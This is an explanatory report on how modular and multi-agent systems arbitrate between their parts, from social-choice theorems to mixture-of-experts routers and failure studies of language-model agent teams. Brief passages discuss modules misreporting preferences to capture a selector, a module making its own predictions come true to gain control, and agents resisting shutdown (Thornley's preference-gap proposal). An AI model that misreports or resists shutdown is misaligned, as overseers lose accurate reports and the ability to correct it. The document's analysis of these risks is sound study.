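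### What the remedies give up

| Remedy | Works best against | Does little against | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hysteresis | Dithering between close rivals | Attractors and local minima | Quick response to a new need |
| Timeout | Long waits with a temporary cause | A trap that returns after a restart | Unfinished work |
| Random tie-breaking | Ties, and agents that keep copying each other | Any stall in which staying has a clear lead | Predictability |
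| Default action | Indecision, if the default is safe | Deciding when to use the default | Progress |

A close contest can still be slow to settle with hysteresis. If a rival needs a lead of 0.12 to take over, an analogue circuit has the most difficulty deciding at a lead of 0.12 instead of 0. Hysteresis helps after the switch because the loser then needs a lead of 0.12 to regain control, which small amounts of noise won't produce. But the bias has to last for the whole task, and it didn't last that long in the cylinder-gathering robot's behavioural trap.

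Timeouts are hard to set, because a short one interrupts tasks that are just slow and a long one prolongs every real stall. Pathfinder's reset was a timeout that got the computer running again without removing the cause. Two robots that meet in a corridor can keep blocking each other forever if both back away for two seconds and then move forward again.

If the two robots each pick a side at random, they have a one in two chance of getting past each other on each try, and only about one chance in 1,000 of still being stuck after ten. But randomness makes faults harder to reproduce, and Lamport doubts that random disturbances can guarantee a quick decision. Such disturbances make it practically impossible to balance a ball on a knife edge on purpose, but a vibration can also push a falling ball back towards balance.

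Random tie-breaking doesn't help an agent leave an attractor, and occasional random actions help only slowly. If the agent with two exits acted randomly on 1% of steps, it would take 150 steps on average to leave. It would also act randomly in places where one wrong step could be harmful.

Lamport shows that a default action only moves the problem. A driver at an unguarded railway crossing who follows the rule "if in doubt, wait" must still decide, before the train arrives, whether there is any doubt. A driver who reaches the crossing early enough gets across and one who arrives too late waits, so by the same continuity argument as for the donkey, some arrival time in between leaves the car on the track when the train comes.

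If drivers always waited for the train, they would have no decision to make, but they would wait even if the train were an hour away. The dangerous range of arrival times may be tiny. Lamport considers it an open question whether such indecision has caused real accidents, partly because investigators are unlikely to look for it.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

Lamport contrasts the crossing with a driver who approaches a tree in the middle of the road and has to pass it on the left or the right. This driver can slow down and, if still undecided, stop before the tree. Stopping is a good default here because the driver might take a long time to choose but won't hit the tree.

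Lamport imagines an aircraft that can't stop in the air and has to fly past a stationary balloon. It can pass above, below or on either side, and if it starts far enough in one of these directions, it passes on that side. So the flight paths from a large loop of starting positions pass all the way around the balloon. If we shrink this loop to a point, the loop of passing positions also shrinks to a point and has to cross the balloon on the way. Some starting positions therefore lead to a collision, even though the pilot has a continuous range of directions to choose from. Good design can make these positions very unlikely, but it can't eliminate them while the aircraft has to keep moving forward.

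In other cases, waiting is safe only for the agent itself, or only for a while. A robot that freezes in front of a fire exit puts people in danger, whereas in an empty corridor it would only waste time. A drone that hovers while its selector compares two landing sites is safe until its battery runs low. If landing takes three minutes, the drone needs a second default, which is to start landing at the nearest safe place while it still has more than three minutes of power, even if the selector hasn't decided.

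## Can any arbitration rule avoid these failures?

No rule for weighing modules' signals can prevent bypass, because a module that bypasses the selector can act without being selected. Lamport's argument also shows that no rule can guarantee a decision by a deadline when the choice depends on a continuous quantity. Capture looks easier to prevent, since it works through signals that the selector receives. But *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming* (Bhat, Isbell and Mateas, 2006) treats modules as voters and applies the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem about elections to show that no rule can have all the properties a designer would want.

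### The five conditions

Suppose each module sends a Q-value for every action, and the selector uses these values to rank the actions. A module "prefers" A to B if it gives A the higher value. Simpkins and Isbell list the five conditions, which in a slightly more exact form are:

- *Universality*: the selector can rank the actions whatever values the modules send.
- *Unanimity*: if every module prefers A to B, the selector ranks A above B.
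- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the ranking of A and B depends only on the modules' values for A and B, not on their values for a third action.
- *Scale invariance*: multiplying all of one module's values by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to all of them, doesn't change the ranking.
- *Non-dictatorship*: no module gets its way on every pair of actions regardless of what the others prefer.

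With three or more actions, no rule meets all five conditions. The ranking must also be consistent, so that if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C. A selector carries out only one action at a time, but it needs a consistent ranking to choose sensibly when some actions become unavailable.

Scale invariance has to cover adding a constant to a module's values as well as multiplying them by one. Otherwise, a selector could meet every condition by ranking actions by how many modules give them a positive value and breaking ties with module 1's values. But a Q-value's sign can be as arbitrary as its size. If a programmer gives AvoidWolf an extra reward of 1 on every step, all its Q-values rise by 10 at γ = 0.9, but its preferences stay the same.

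### Why majority choice fails

Imagine a house robot whose three modules rank three actions like this:

| Module | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | Vacuum | Patrol | Recharge |
| Security | Patrol | Recharge | Vacuum |
| Battery | Recharge | Vacuum | Patrol |

Two of the three modules rank vacuuming above patrolling, two rank patrolling above recharging, and two rank recharging above vacuuming, so majority preference is circular. If the selector compares two actions and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of comparison decides what the robot does. If the selector keeps switching to whichever action a majority ranks above the current one, the robot keeps cycling through the three actions forever, even if its sensors are perfect and the modules' rankings never change.

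### Why only a dictator remains

The first step of the proof shows that the selector can't use the size of a module's preference. Independence means that it can use only two numbers per module when it ranks two actions. FindFood's values for going right and left were 0.80 and 0.62. Subtracting 0.62 from both and dividing by 0.18 turns them into 1 and 0, and a similar calculation does the same to any other pair in which the first number is larger. Scale invariance requires the selector to treat all these pairs alike. It can therefore use only which action each module prefers, so it is again limited to counting votes.

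A group of modules can *force* A over B if the selector ranks A above B when everyone in the group prefers A and every other module prefers B. Suppose a group can force vacuuming over patrolling, and its members rank vacuuming first, patrolling second and recharging third, while all the other modules put patrolling first and rank the other two either way. The selector ranks vacuuming above patrolling because the group can force this, and patrolling above recharging because every module agrees. Consistency then puts vacuuming above recharging, however the other modules rank those two. By independence, this result can't depend on where the modules rank patrolling, so the selector puts vacuuming above recharging whenever everyone in the group does. Similar arguments show that the group can decide the order of every pair.

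The last step uses the robot's circle of preferences. All the modules together have control, by unanimity. Any controlling group of two or more can be split into two parts. Suppose the first part has the Cleaning ranking, the second has the Security ranking, and any modules outside the group have the Battery ranking. Both parts prefer patrolling to recharging, so the selector ranks patrolling higher. If it also ranks vacuuming above recharging, the first part has forced this alone, because no other module prefers it. If it doesn't, it must rank patrolling above vacuuming, because patrolling already ranks above recharging, and only the second part prefers that. Either way, a smaller group has control. Repeating the split leaves one module, the dictator.

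The theorem shows that some possible set of modules defeats a rule, not how often the rule will fail. A designer who knows the modules may be able to rule those sets out. For example, *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter, covers *single-peaked* preferences, where options lie along a line and each voter likes them less the further they are from its favourite. If three modules prefer speeds of 2, 5 and 9 km/h, the selector can pick the middle one, 5. The module that prefers 9 gains nothing by reporting 100, and if it reports 3, the robot slows to 3. The same rule could fail for steering. In the road scene with the crate and the ditch, the obstacle module rated both hard turns high and going straight low, so its preferences had two peaks.

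### Dishonest reports are a separate problem

Simpkins and Isbell write that independence stops a module from influencing the choice by misreporting its preferences, but this conflates two theorems. Arrow's theorem takes the modules' preferences as given and would hold even if every module reported them truthfully. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, addresses misreporting. It applies to rules that pick a single winner from three or more possible winners, when modules may have any preferences. If no module can ever get a better result by misreporting, such a rule is a dictatorship.

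The rabbit shows the difference. Suppose the selector rescales each module's values so that its best action scores 1 and its worst scores 0, then adds them up. With only right and left available, the result was a tie. Now add a third action, entering the wolf's den:

| | Right | Left | Wolf's den |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindFood's Q-value | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| AvoidWolf's Q-value | −0.40 | 0.95 | −20 |
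| FindFood, rescaled | 1 | 0 | 0.44 |
| AvoidWolf, rescaled | 0.94 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1.94** | **1.00** | **0.44** |

The den is so bad that meeting the wolf on the path looks almost as good as escaping. The rabbit goes right and the wolf eats it. This breaks independence even though every value is honest and the den comes last. AvoidWolf could restore the tie by reporting −0.40 for the den instead of −20, which would be the kind of misreport that Gibbard and Satterthwaite studied.

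*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), which has ethical theories vote inside a single agent, describes the same fault with an option called "doomsday". Deleting options that no theory favors doesn't fix the fault, because a third theory that prefers doomsday would bring the option back even if the agent gave that theory very little credence. Nash voting, another method in the paper, avoids the fault but doesn't account for how much is at stake and misses compromises.

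People can also misrepresent their preferences without voting. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) applies Gibbard's result to an AI system that learns what several people want by watching them act. Unless one person decides everything or only two outcomes are possible, someone may gain by acting as if they want something else.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem matters for modules that can work out which report would benefit them, as language-model agents did under the Boston matching rule. It gives no further reason to distrust a faulty altimeter, because the altimeter's errors don't depend on the selector's rule. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out, in discussing learning from several people's judgements, that every way of combining preferences gives up some desirable condition and that designers seldom state which. This applies equally to combining the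 preferences of modules.

### Putting values on one scale

Most additive selectors give up scale invariance. The best argument for adding values comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose the modules and the agent as a whole all judge risky options by their expected utility, using the same probabilities. Suppose also that the agent is indifferent between two options whenever every module is. Harsanyi proved that the agent's utility must then be a weighted sum of the modules' utilities (plus a constant, which doesn't affect any choice):

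U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ.

The theorem supports adding the modules' scores but doesn't supply the weights, which someone has to adjust whenever a module's scale changes. A selector could instead choose the action whose lowest score from any module is highest, but this also needs a common scale because it compares modules' scores directly.

### Lotteries and turns

A selector that picks a module at random and follows it needs no common scale, and no module can gain by misreporting its preferences. But it can't find compromises. In the road scene, every draw sends the vehicle into the ditch or the crate, just as every fixed ranking did. Gibbard later proved that chance offers little more than this, because random rules that never reward misreporting are all mixtures of rules in which one voter decides and rules that allow only two outcomes.

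Drawing a new module at every step would also cause dithering. With two equally likely modules, the chance that the current one keeps control for the next ten steps is about one in 1,000. The selector could draw once per task instead, but an unlucky draw would then last the whole task.

Bhat and colleagues suggested scheduling instead of voting, with the designer stating openly how to trade one task off against another. The cleaning module might get three hours a day and the security module five. The designer then weighs a clean floor against a safe building when setting the hours, and the agent doesn't have to do so at every step. Scheduling works for jobs that can wait, but it would suit the rabbit badly because a single step under FindFood's control can be fatal when the wolf is close. If AvoidWolf could interrupt FindFood's turn, the selector would again have to decide how urgent an interruption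 must be.

### Making modules pay

Payments can discourage modules from exaggerating. The selector picks the action with the highest total value, and any module whose report changes the choice pays an amount equal to the loss this causes the others. In Humphrys's example, module A valued actions 1 and 2 at 1.1 and 1.0, and module B valued them at 0 and 0.9. Under this rule, the selector would pick action 2, and B would pay 0.1 because A would have received 1.1 from action 1 but gets only 1.0.

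| Module A's reports for actions 1 and 2 | Choice | Payment | What A ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 and 1.0 (honest) | Action 2 | B pays 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 5.0 and 1.0 (exaggerated) | Action 1 | A pays 0.9 | 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2 |

A module that exaggerates wins control but pays more than it gains. This deters exaggeration only if the module treats a payment of 0.9 as equivalent to losing 0.9 of its reward. The payment has no effect on a faulty sensor or on a module that doesn't learn from what it pays. It also doesn't correct a real difference in scale. If A's rewards really were ten times as large, it would value the actions at 11 and 10, win control with an honest report, pay 0.9 and still have a net gain of 0.1.

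In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues avoid the difference in scale by giving modules no separate goals. Each module bids for the right to act. The winner changes the situation and in effect sells the result to the next winner. Money enters this economy only as reward for the whole task, so a module profits by making the situation more valuable to the modules that act after it. The auction makes the best solution for the whole agent an equilibrium, meaning that no module can gain by changing only its own bids, but learning modules may not reach it. The auction also depends on a correct reward for the whole task, as Arbi-Q does.

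### A ruler from outside, or a domain for each module

Bhat and colleagues also argued for a "benevolent dictator", a selector with its own objective, and Arbi-Q is one version. Simpkins and Isbell suggest that Arrow's other conditions will still hold if we count the selector as a special module that is allowed to be a dictator. But Arrow proved only that a rule meeting the other conditions must be a dictatorship, which doesn't imply that every dictatorship meets them.

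Arbi-Q can break independence. Suppose it follows module 1, which chooses action A. A harmful action C then becomes available, and module 1 prefers it to A. Arbi-Q learns that module 1's recommendations have got worse and switches to module 2, which chooses B. Adding C has changed the agent's choice from A to B, even though A is still available and the agent never takes C.

A designer might also give each module the final say over its own actions, as when the legs and the jaw have separate selectors. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) describes a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen that such rights can conflict with unanimous preferences. For example, a robot with a dirty camera lens might have a module for each arm. The left arm's module ranks leaving the lens dirty first, cleaning it with the left arm second, and cleaning it with the right arm last, because the right arm would scratch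 it. The right arm's module ranks cleaning with the left arm first, cleaning with the right arm second, and leaving the lens dirty last. Each module decides only whether its own arm cleans the lens. The left module decides against it, so the right arm cleans the lens, although both modules rank cleaning with the left arm higher.

### Does a shared designer solve the problem?

Simpkins and Isbell point out that in all earlier work on modular reinforcement learning, a single team wrote all of a system's modules, with comparable reward scales. These systems don't need scale invariance, so Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out an additive selector like Russell and Zimdars's.

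But one designer can still misjudge how much a fire matters compared with a dirty floor. The modules' scales can also stop matching later, for example if an engineer retrains one module with a different discount factor. A shared designer can more easily limit the range of preferences the selector has to handle, at least until the modules start learning in use.

Training the parts together can set the scales without anyone choosing them, as it did for the selector by Gupta and colleagues. But the learned weights suit the modules and situations covered in training, so replacing a module afterwards could make them wrong. One test is to retrain one module with its rewards multiplied by ten, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the agent behaves differently. If it does, the common scale depends on that module staying the same.

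If every module learns from the same reward for the whole agent, their goals no longer conflict, but they can still give different probabilities for the same event, for example if one uses the camera and another the wheel sensors. Harsanyi's theorem then doesn't apply, even if one person wrote every module.

### Parts with vetoes

An agent could also have no single part in charge. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the alignment researcher John Wentworth describes an agent as a committee in which every member can veto a change. For example, a committee might have two members, one who wants pepperoni on a pizza and one who wants mushrooms. If we write their utilities as a pair, with the pepperoni lover's first, plain cheese is (0, 0), pepperoni is (1, 0), mushroom is (0, 1) and both toppings together are (1, 1). The committee accepts a change only if neither number falls. It will swap plain cheese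 for either topping, and either topping for both, but it won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or vice versa.

Nobody can exploit this committee by charging it to trade in a circle, because it rejects any trade that leaves a member worse off. Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as they contain no circles. The minimum number of members it needs is called the *order dimension* of the preferences, which is two in the pizza example.

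The veto rule avoids Arrow's result by leaving some pairs unranked. It otherwise meets the five conditions, and exaggerating a loss is useless because the size of the loss doesn't matter. But the rule makes the agent slow to change. If each of ten modules independently objects to half of all proposed changes, the committee accepts only about one in 1,000. A faulty module that objects to everything can stop the agent completely.

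Keeping things as they are can also be dangerous. Suppose the vehicle in the road scene is driving straight at the crate, and each module vetoes any change that lowers its score. The goal module gave its highest score, +1.0, to going straight, so it vetoes every turn, including the hard left that would save the vehicle.

Wentworth's main example is a financial market, where traders accept only deals that don't harm them. They never agree to redistribute their wealth, so the market's later behaviour depends on who happened to become rich. The behaviour of an agent built this way would depend on its history as well as its current situation, which would make it harder to test.

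### Bargaining

Bargaining theory offers a way for parts to accept some losses in return for gains elsewhere. *The Nash Arbitration Scheme* describes John Nash's proof that an arbitrator who meets a few conditions must choose the agreement with the largest product of gains, measured from what each party gets if they don't agree. Suppose two modules have three possible agreements:

| Agreement | Gains of modules 1 and 2 | Product | Product if module 1's values are ten times as large | Product if module 1's fallback improves by 1.5 |
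|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 and 1 | 4 | 40 | 2.5 |
| Y | 2 and 3 | **6** | **60** | 1.5 |
| Z | 1 and 4 | 4 | 40 | Module 1 refuses |

The selector still chooses Y after the tenfold change. But the product breaks Arrow's independence condition, because the ranking of X and Y depends on the modules' values for a third option, the fallback. Raising module 1's value for the fallback by 1.5 moves the choice to X, the option module 1 values most. A module could therefore capture this selector without misreporting anything, by making the fallback less bad for itself.

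*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats each part of an agent as a set of probabilities for different outcomes, and examines when the parts can form a unified agent that leaves every one of them strictly better off. The paper proves that this is impossible if there are only two outcomes or if the group averages the parts' probabilities. With three or more outcomes, it can be possible if the probabilities are combined in another way. The proof does not show that training will produce such an agent.

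### Would the parts merge?

Wentworth later changed his mind about committees with vetoes. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell credit Nate Soares with the argument that the members would do better by merging into a single agent with one utility function. They imagine sharing a pizza, with these utilities:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
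| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

From time to time, someone offers to replace John and David's pizza with one chosen at random, and either can refuse. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

David and John could sign a contract in which each sometimes gives up a veto. Suppose that without a contract they end up with mushroom 40% of the time, anchovy 30% and pepperoni 30%. Before any offers arrive, they draw lots to decide which vetoes to drop. They set the odds so that 10 percentage points move from mushroom to anchovy and another 10 from anchovy to pepperoni. Mushroom falls to 30%, anchovy stays at 30% and pepperoni rises to 40%. David's average utility rises from 1.9 to 2.0 and John's from 2.0 to 2.1.

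The group can gain in this way whenever it prefers B to A but has no preference between a third option C and either of them. Once no such case remains, a single utility function can describe the group's preferences. The original example with two toppings has no such case, because the committee ranks plain cheese below both toppings and the combination above both, so its members would gain nothing by merging.

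Wentworth and Lorell list several weaknesses in their argument. The members ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign the contract, which makes more sense if a designer, evolution or a training process sets the terms for them. If the members disagree about which offers are likely, they may not find odds that suit them both, although a bet or insurance might help. The members could also fail to agree on which of several good contracts to sign.

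Another reply is that an agent that plans ahead could avoid obvious losses, without committing itself to one permanent ranking, by always picking a plan for which no alternative is better in every member's view. The dispute matters partly because the philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed using gaps in an agent's preferences to keep it from resisting shutdown. If training tends to close such gaps, a veto that works when engineers install it may not last. So far, the case for merging is theoretical, and Wentworth and Lorell present it as a sketch rather than a rigorous proof.

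### When the parts have different beliefs

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) studies two parties who build a machine to act for both of them but disagree about the facts. Suppose two modules want the same hour of a robot's time tomorrow. Module 1 thinks the chance of rain is 80%, and module 2 thinks it is 40%. If they split the hour evenly, each gets 0.5 hours. If they instead agree that module 1 gets the whole hour if it rains and module 2 gets it if it stays dry, module 1 expects 0.8 hours and module 2 expects 0.6, so both prefer this bet to the even split.

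Critch proved that any policy must work like this if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other. At each moment, it maximises

w₁P₁E₁ + w₂P₂E₂.

Here, w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights. P₁ is the probability of the machine's observations so far under party 1's beliefs, given the machine's actions, and E₁ is party 1's current expected utility. P₂ and E₂ are the same for party 2. If the parties have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal and the formula becomes Harsanyi's weighted sum. If their beliefs differ, weight shifts to the party that predicts better. For example, if the starting weights are equal and each of five observations was twice as likely under party 1's beliefs as under party 2's, party 1 would end up with 97% of the weight.

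Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Modules that share their evidence might come to agree, which would stop the shift.

Shifting control to the better predictor made sense in the selector for habit and planning because both systems pursued the same rewards. In Critch's result, the better predictor's goals gain weight whether or not those goals are better for anyone else. A module could also gain weight by making its predictions come true. For example, the patrol module might predict how fast the battery will drain and then adjust the lamp to match.

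This kind of deal would be risky for a safety module. Suppose a cautious module estimates the chance of an accident at 5% a day and a delivery module estimates it at 0.1%. If they start with equal weights, 60 days without an accident leave the cautious module with less than 5% of the weight. Even if the true risk were 1% a day, ten times the delivery module's estimate, there would be a 55% chance of going 60 days without an accident. An accident would multiply the cautious module's weight relative to the delivery module's by 50, but only after the harm was done. A designer who wants the safety module to keep its influence has to fix its weight in advance, even though both modules would have rated the bet higher.

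## How do these failures appear in systems built from language models?

Systems built from language models can contain three different kinds of selector. A router inside some models sends each *token* (a word or part of a word) to a few of many small networks. A router in front of a chatbot may choose which of several models answers a question. In a team of agents, a coordinator divides a task and combines the results. Capture and deadlock are mainly a concern in teams of agents, where modules send reports and may compete for resources.

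### Routers inside a model

A *mixture-of-experts* model replaces some of its layers with parallel networks, called experts, and a small router. *RouterInterp* (2026) gives the usual formula. The router calculates a score hᵢ for each expert from the token and turns the scores of all n experts into shares:

gᵢ = exp(hᵢ) / (exp(h₁) + … + exp(hₙ)).

The layer then runs only the k experts with the largest shares, multiplies each one's output by its share and adds up the results. If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and 0, their shares are 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. With k = 2, the layer's output is 0.61 times the first expert's output plus 0.22 times the second's. The other two experts have no effect on this token and get no training signal from it.

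In *routing collapse*, which Shazeer and colleagues described in 2017, the router uses only a few experts and the rest stay undertrained. *Robust Experts* (2025) explains that random starting weights and random batches of data favour some experts before training begins. Those experts then improve faster, so the router sends them more tokens. *Routing in Gradient Space* (2026) models this feedback with two experts and proves that the router eventually sends everything to the expert with even a tiny early advantage, provided that expert doesn't start out less competent than the other.

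A simplified example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Two experts start with equal skill, but the first has a router score 0.1 higher. In each round of training, each expert's skill grows by the share of tokens it receives, and then the gap between their router scores grows by the gap in their skill.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert's share | 52% | 54% | 57% | 63% | 74% | 89% | 98% |

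Routing collapse is bad judgement that the router learns in training, rather than capture, because no expert sends a false signal. Each choice is reasonable given what the experts can currently do, but the router gets no evidence of what the neglected expert could have learned. Similarly, a robot that always takes the lift cannot detect that the corridor has reopened.

The classic remedy is to add a penalty for uneven use during training. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives it as

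penalty = αn(f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + fₙPₙ),

where fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that expert i receives, Pᵢ is its average share from the router, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With four equally used experts, the penalty is α. If one expert gets everything, it is 4α.

This *load balancing* also keeps the hardware evenly busy, but according to the survey, a model may need uneven specialisation. If 60% of the training text is English, for example, making four experts share the work equally could send some English tokens to a less suitable expert. *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* (2026) warns that the penalty can work against the model's main training goal and so slow learning or limit the final quality.

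Some newer methods change the selection rule instead. *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) describes one that adds a bias to each expert's score and adjusts that bias according to the expert's recent load. An overloaded expert then needs a higher score to win, which is the reverse of hysteresis. The paper also cites an argument that, in openly available models, load is balanced early in training, experts then settle into stable specialisation, and some balance is finally given up in favour of quality.

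An expert is a much weaker module than an agent with a goal. It has no reward of its own, because all the experts and the router learn from the same prediction errors. It can't raise its own score when the model is in use, because the router calculates the score from the token. It also controls nothing outside the model. Routing collapse wastes capacity, but it provides little evidence about what happens when modules have different goals.

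### Routers that choose a model

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router. According to VentureBeat, the router assigned each prompt to one of four variants (regular, mini, nano and pro), with an optional "thinking" mode for harder tasks. On 8 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the "autoswitcher" had been broken for part of the previous day, so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" (post reproduced in Willison, 2025).

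Altman's explanation suggests that hard questions had been going to weaker variants or getting too little thinking. The selector itself had stopped working, as it did in the rats when researchers disabled the brake on their orienting movements, so this was not capture, bypass or deadlock.

OpenAI responded by adjusting the router's "decision boundary" so that people would get the right model more often. It also promised to show more clearly which model was answering, make thinking easier to switch on by hand, and let Plus subscribers keep using GPT-4o, an older model. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reports that Altman was answering users' complaints on X and Reddit.

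Adjusting a router's difficulty boundary corrects how it chooses between models. Suppose a router sends every question with an estimated difficulty above 0.7 to a slower, stronger model. Lowering the boundary to 0.5 gives a question rated 0.6 a better answer at a higher cost. But adjusting the boundary doesn't help when the router is broken. In that case, it helps more to show users which model is answering, so they can tell a weak model from a faulty router, and to let them override the router manually.

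Even a working router can make a product unpredictable. Ethan Mollick, quoted in Willison (2025), complained that people asking "GPT-5" sometimes got the best available AI and sometimes one of the worst, and that it might switch within a conversation. Such a switch is not necessarily dithering, since an easy question may follow a hard one. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, suggested that routers might still be the future of AI.

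A router's accuracy also depends on what it reads. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave several routers 26 tasks and four ways of handling each. Ten of the tasks had missing or misleading labels but clear descriptions. A router that relied on keywords and labels got all ten wrong, while one that always made the same choice got two right. A simple program that compared the words in each description with examples got all ten right, as did a language model. The tasks themselves were easy, so the result shows that the labels caused the failures. It doesn't show how often such routers fail in practice, because the researchers chose these tasks to make labels unreliable.

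### What goes wrong in teams of agents

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined more than 200 tasks across seven systems. Expert annotators first read over 150 records of agents' conversations without a fixed list of faults to look for. They noted what went wrong and grouped their notes, continuing until new records revealed no new kinds of failure.

Three annotators then labelled the same records independently. Their agreement was initially weak, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They rewrote the definitions until kappa reached 0.88. A language model that labelled records reached a kappa of 0.77 against the human labels.

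The result was a list of 14 failure modes in three categories. Problems with specification and system design made up 41.8% of the recorded failures, misalignment between agents 36.9%, and poor checking of results 21.3%. The table lists the nine most common modes and shows how each fits the terms used in this report.

| Failure mode | Share of failures | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating steps | 17.1% | A stall if it never ends |
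| Acting against its own stated reasoning | 14.0% | Ordinary error |
| Not asking for clarification | 11.7% | Ordinary error |
| Not following the task's specification | 11.0% | Ordinary error |
| Not recognising when to stop | 9.8% | A stall if nothing else ends the run |
| Stopping too early | 7.8% | Bypass if the agent had no authority to stop, otherwise an ordinary error |
| Drifting away from the task | 7.2% | Ordinary error |
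| Missing or incomplete checks | 6.8% | Ordinary error that makes capture easier |
| Incorrect checks | 6.7% | Ordinary error that makes capture easier |

At most 27% of the failures were stalls, and the true share is probably lower because a repeated step is often just another attempt. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same list to another system and found repeated steps in 71% of one model's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones.

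These frequencies come from particular designs and older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the agents in each system shared a coordinator and a workspace, and that some of the failure modes don't arise when each agent keeps its own records. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a separate study of problems reported by developers, found that orchestration and execution was the largest category, at 22.0%. One developer's chain of agents stopped after running the first agent.

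### When the coordinator asks the wrong question

Controlled experiments can show whether a coordinator causes errors that a single agent would avoid. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (*Lost in Delegation*, 2026) asked four models from 2025 to look up simple facts, such as the publication years of five books. In one setup, a single agent searched the web itself. In the others, a coordinator without web access could send each item to a subagent, a fresh copy of the same model with web access. The coordinator saw only the subagents' final answers.

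The table gives the average accuracy for facts from before and after the models' training data ended.

| Setup | Older facts | Newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| No web search | 53% | 1% |
| Single agent with search | 77% | 75% |
| Coordinator may delegate or answer itself | 74% | 64% |
| Coordinator must delegate | 77% | 66% |

Delegation hurt most when the coordinator knew nothing about the subject. The worst case was GPT-5 on recent economic growth rates, where accuracy fell from 89% with a single agent to 35% when the coordinator had to delegate. A smaller search budget doesn't explain the drop, because the subagents together could make up to twice as many searches as the single agent.

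One cause was that coordinators added false details to the questions. GPT-5 was asked when the 2026 book *The Night We Met* came out, but it told its subagent to find the release year of a song with the same title. The subagent correctly answered 2015. This was an ordinary error by the coordinator, not capture, because even a perfect subagent would have given the same answer.

The case of *The Calamity Club*, another 2026 book, is less clear. GPT-5, the coordinator, sent the subagent a query for the release year of a film with that title. The book's correct year appeared three times in the subagent's search results, but the subagent returned a guess of 1913, which the coordinator adopted. The final answer followed a module's bad report, as in capture, but the coordinator's query had helped produce that report.

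Coordinators also lost information about failed searches. When a website blocked access to a page, single agents got 73% of the affected items right, compared with 54% when the coordinator had to delegate. A single agent can detect that a page is blocked and try another, but a coordinator receives only what the subagent reports. Telling subagents to report blocked pages raised GPT-5's accuracy on recent growth rates from 35% to 44% when it had to delegate, but lowered the accuracy of GPT-OSS, an open model, from 73% to 64%.

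Accepting every report would not be a good fix, because subagents are sometimes wrong. Coordinators sometimes rejected correct answers too, but this was rare (about 0.3% of cases). One rejected 2016, the correct year for a book, because it had recalled the year as 2022. Coordinators also asked for the same work again after 6% to 9% of correct answers.

### Errors that spread

Chen and colleagues inserted faults into a chain of calculations carried out by Claude Sonnet 4.6, testing each type of fault 30 times. When a tool failed, the model did the calculation itself and always got the right final answer. When the instructions were ambiguous, it succeeded 30% of the time. When earlier information was corrupted, two agents' results conflicted, or an agent acted too early, it never succeeded.

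Retrying didn't help with those last three faults because they persisted. The corrupted information had much the same effect as the false altimeter reading in the Schiphol crash.

The results are less informative about how often this happens in real teams. In a chain of calculations, one wrong number makes every later number wrong unless an agent notices it, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains why errors spread further in longer chains. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a less artificial example, a forecasting case in which later agents in a chain turned thin evidence from earlier ones into a confident probability without checking it.

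A coordinator can also stop errors from spreading if it checks results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that designs with a verification step contained errors better than agents working independently. The benefit comes from the check, so a coordinator that only passes reports along may help little.

### Who has the final say?

Some teams of agents discuss a problem until they agree. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer with 500 that ended in a right one. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups (35%). In the failed debates, agents much more often agreed too early (71% compared with 20%) and stuck with a wrong framing of the problem (60% compared with 8%).

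Reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful debates, which suggests that success depends on whether a team corrects its mistakes. The other differences are less surprising, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has, almost by definition, failed to correct a mistake. The labels for failed debates also drew on summaries of how they failed, while the labeling process for successful debates hid the outcome.

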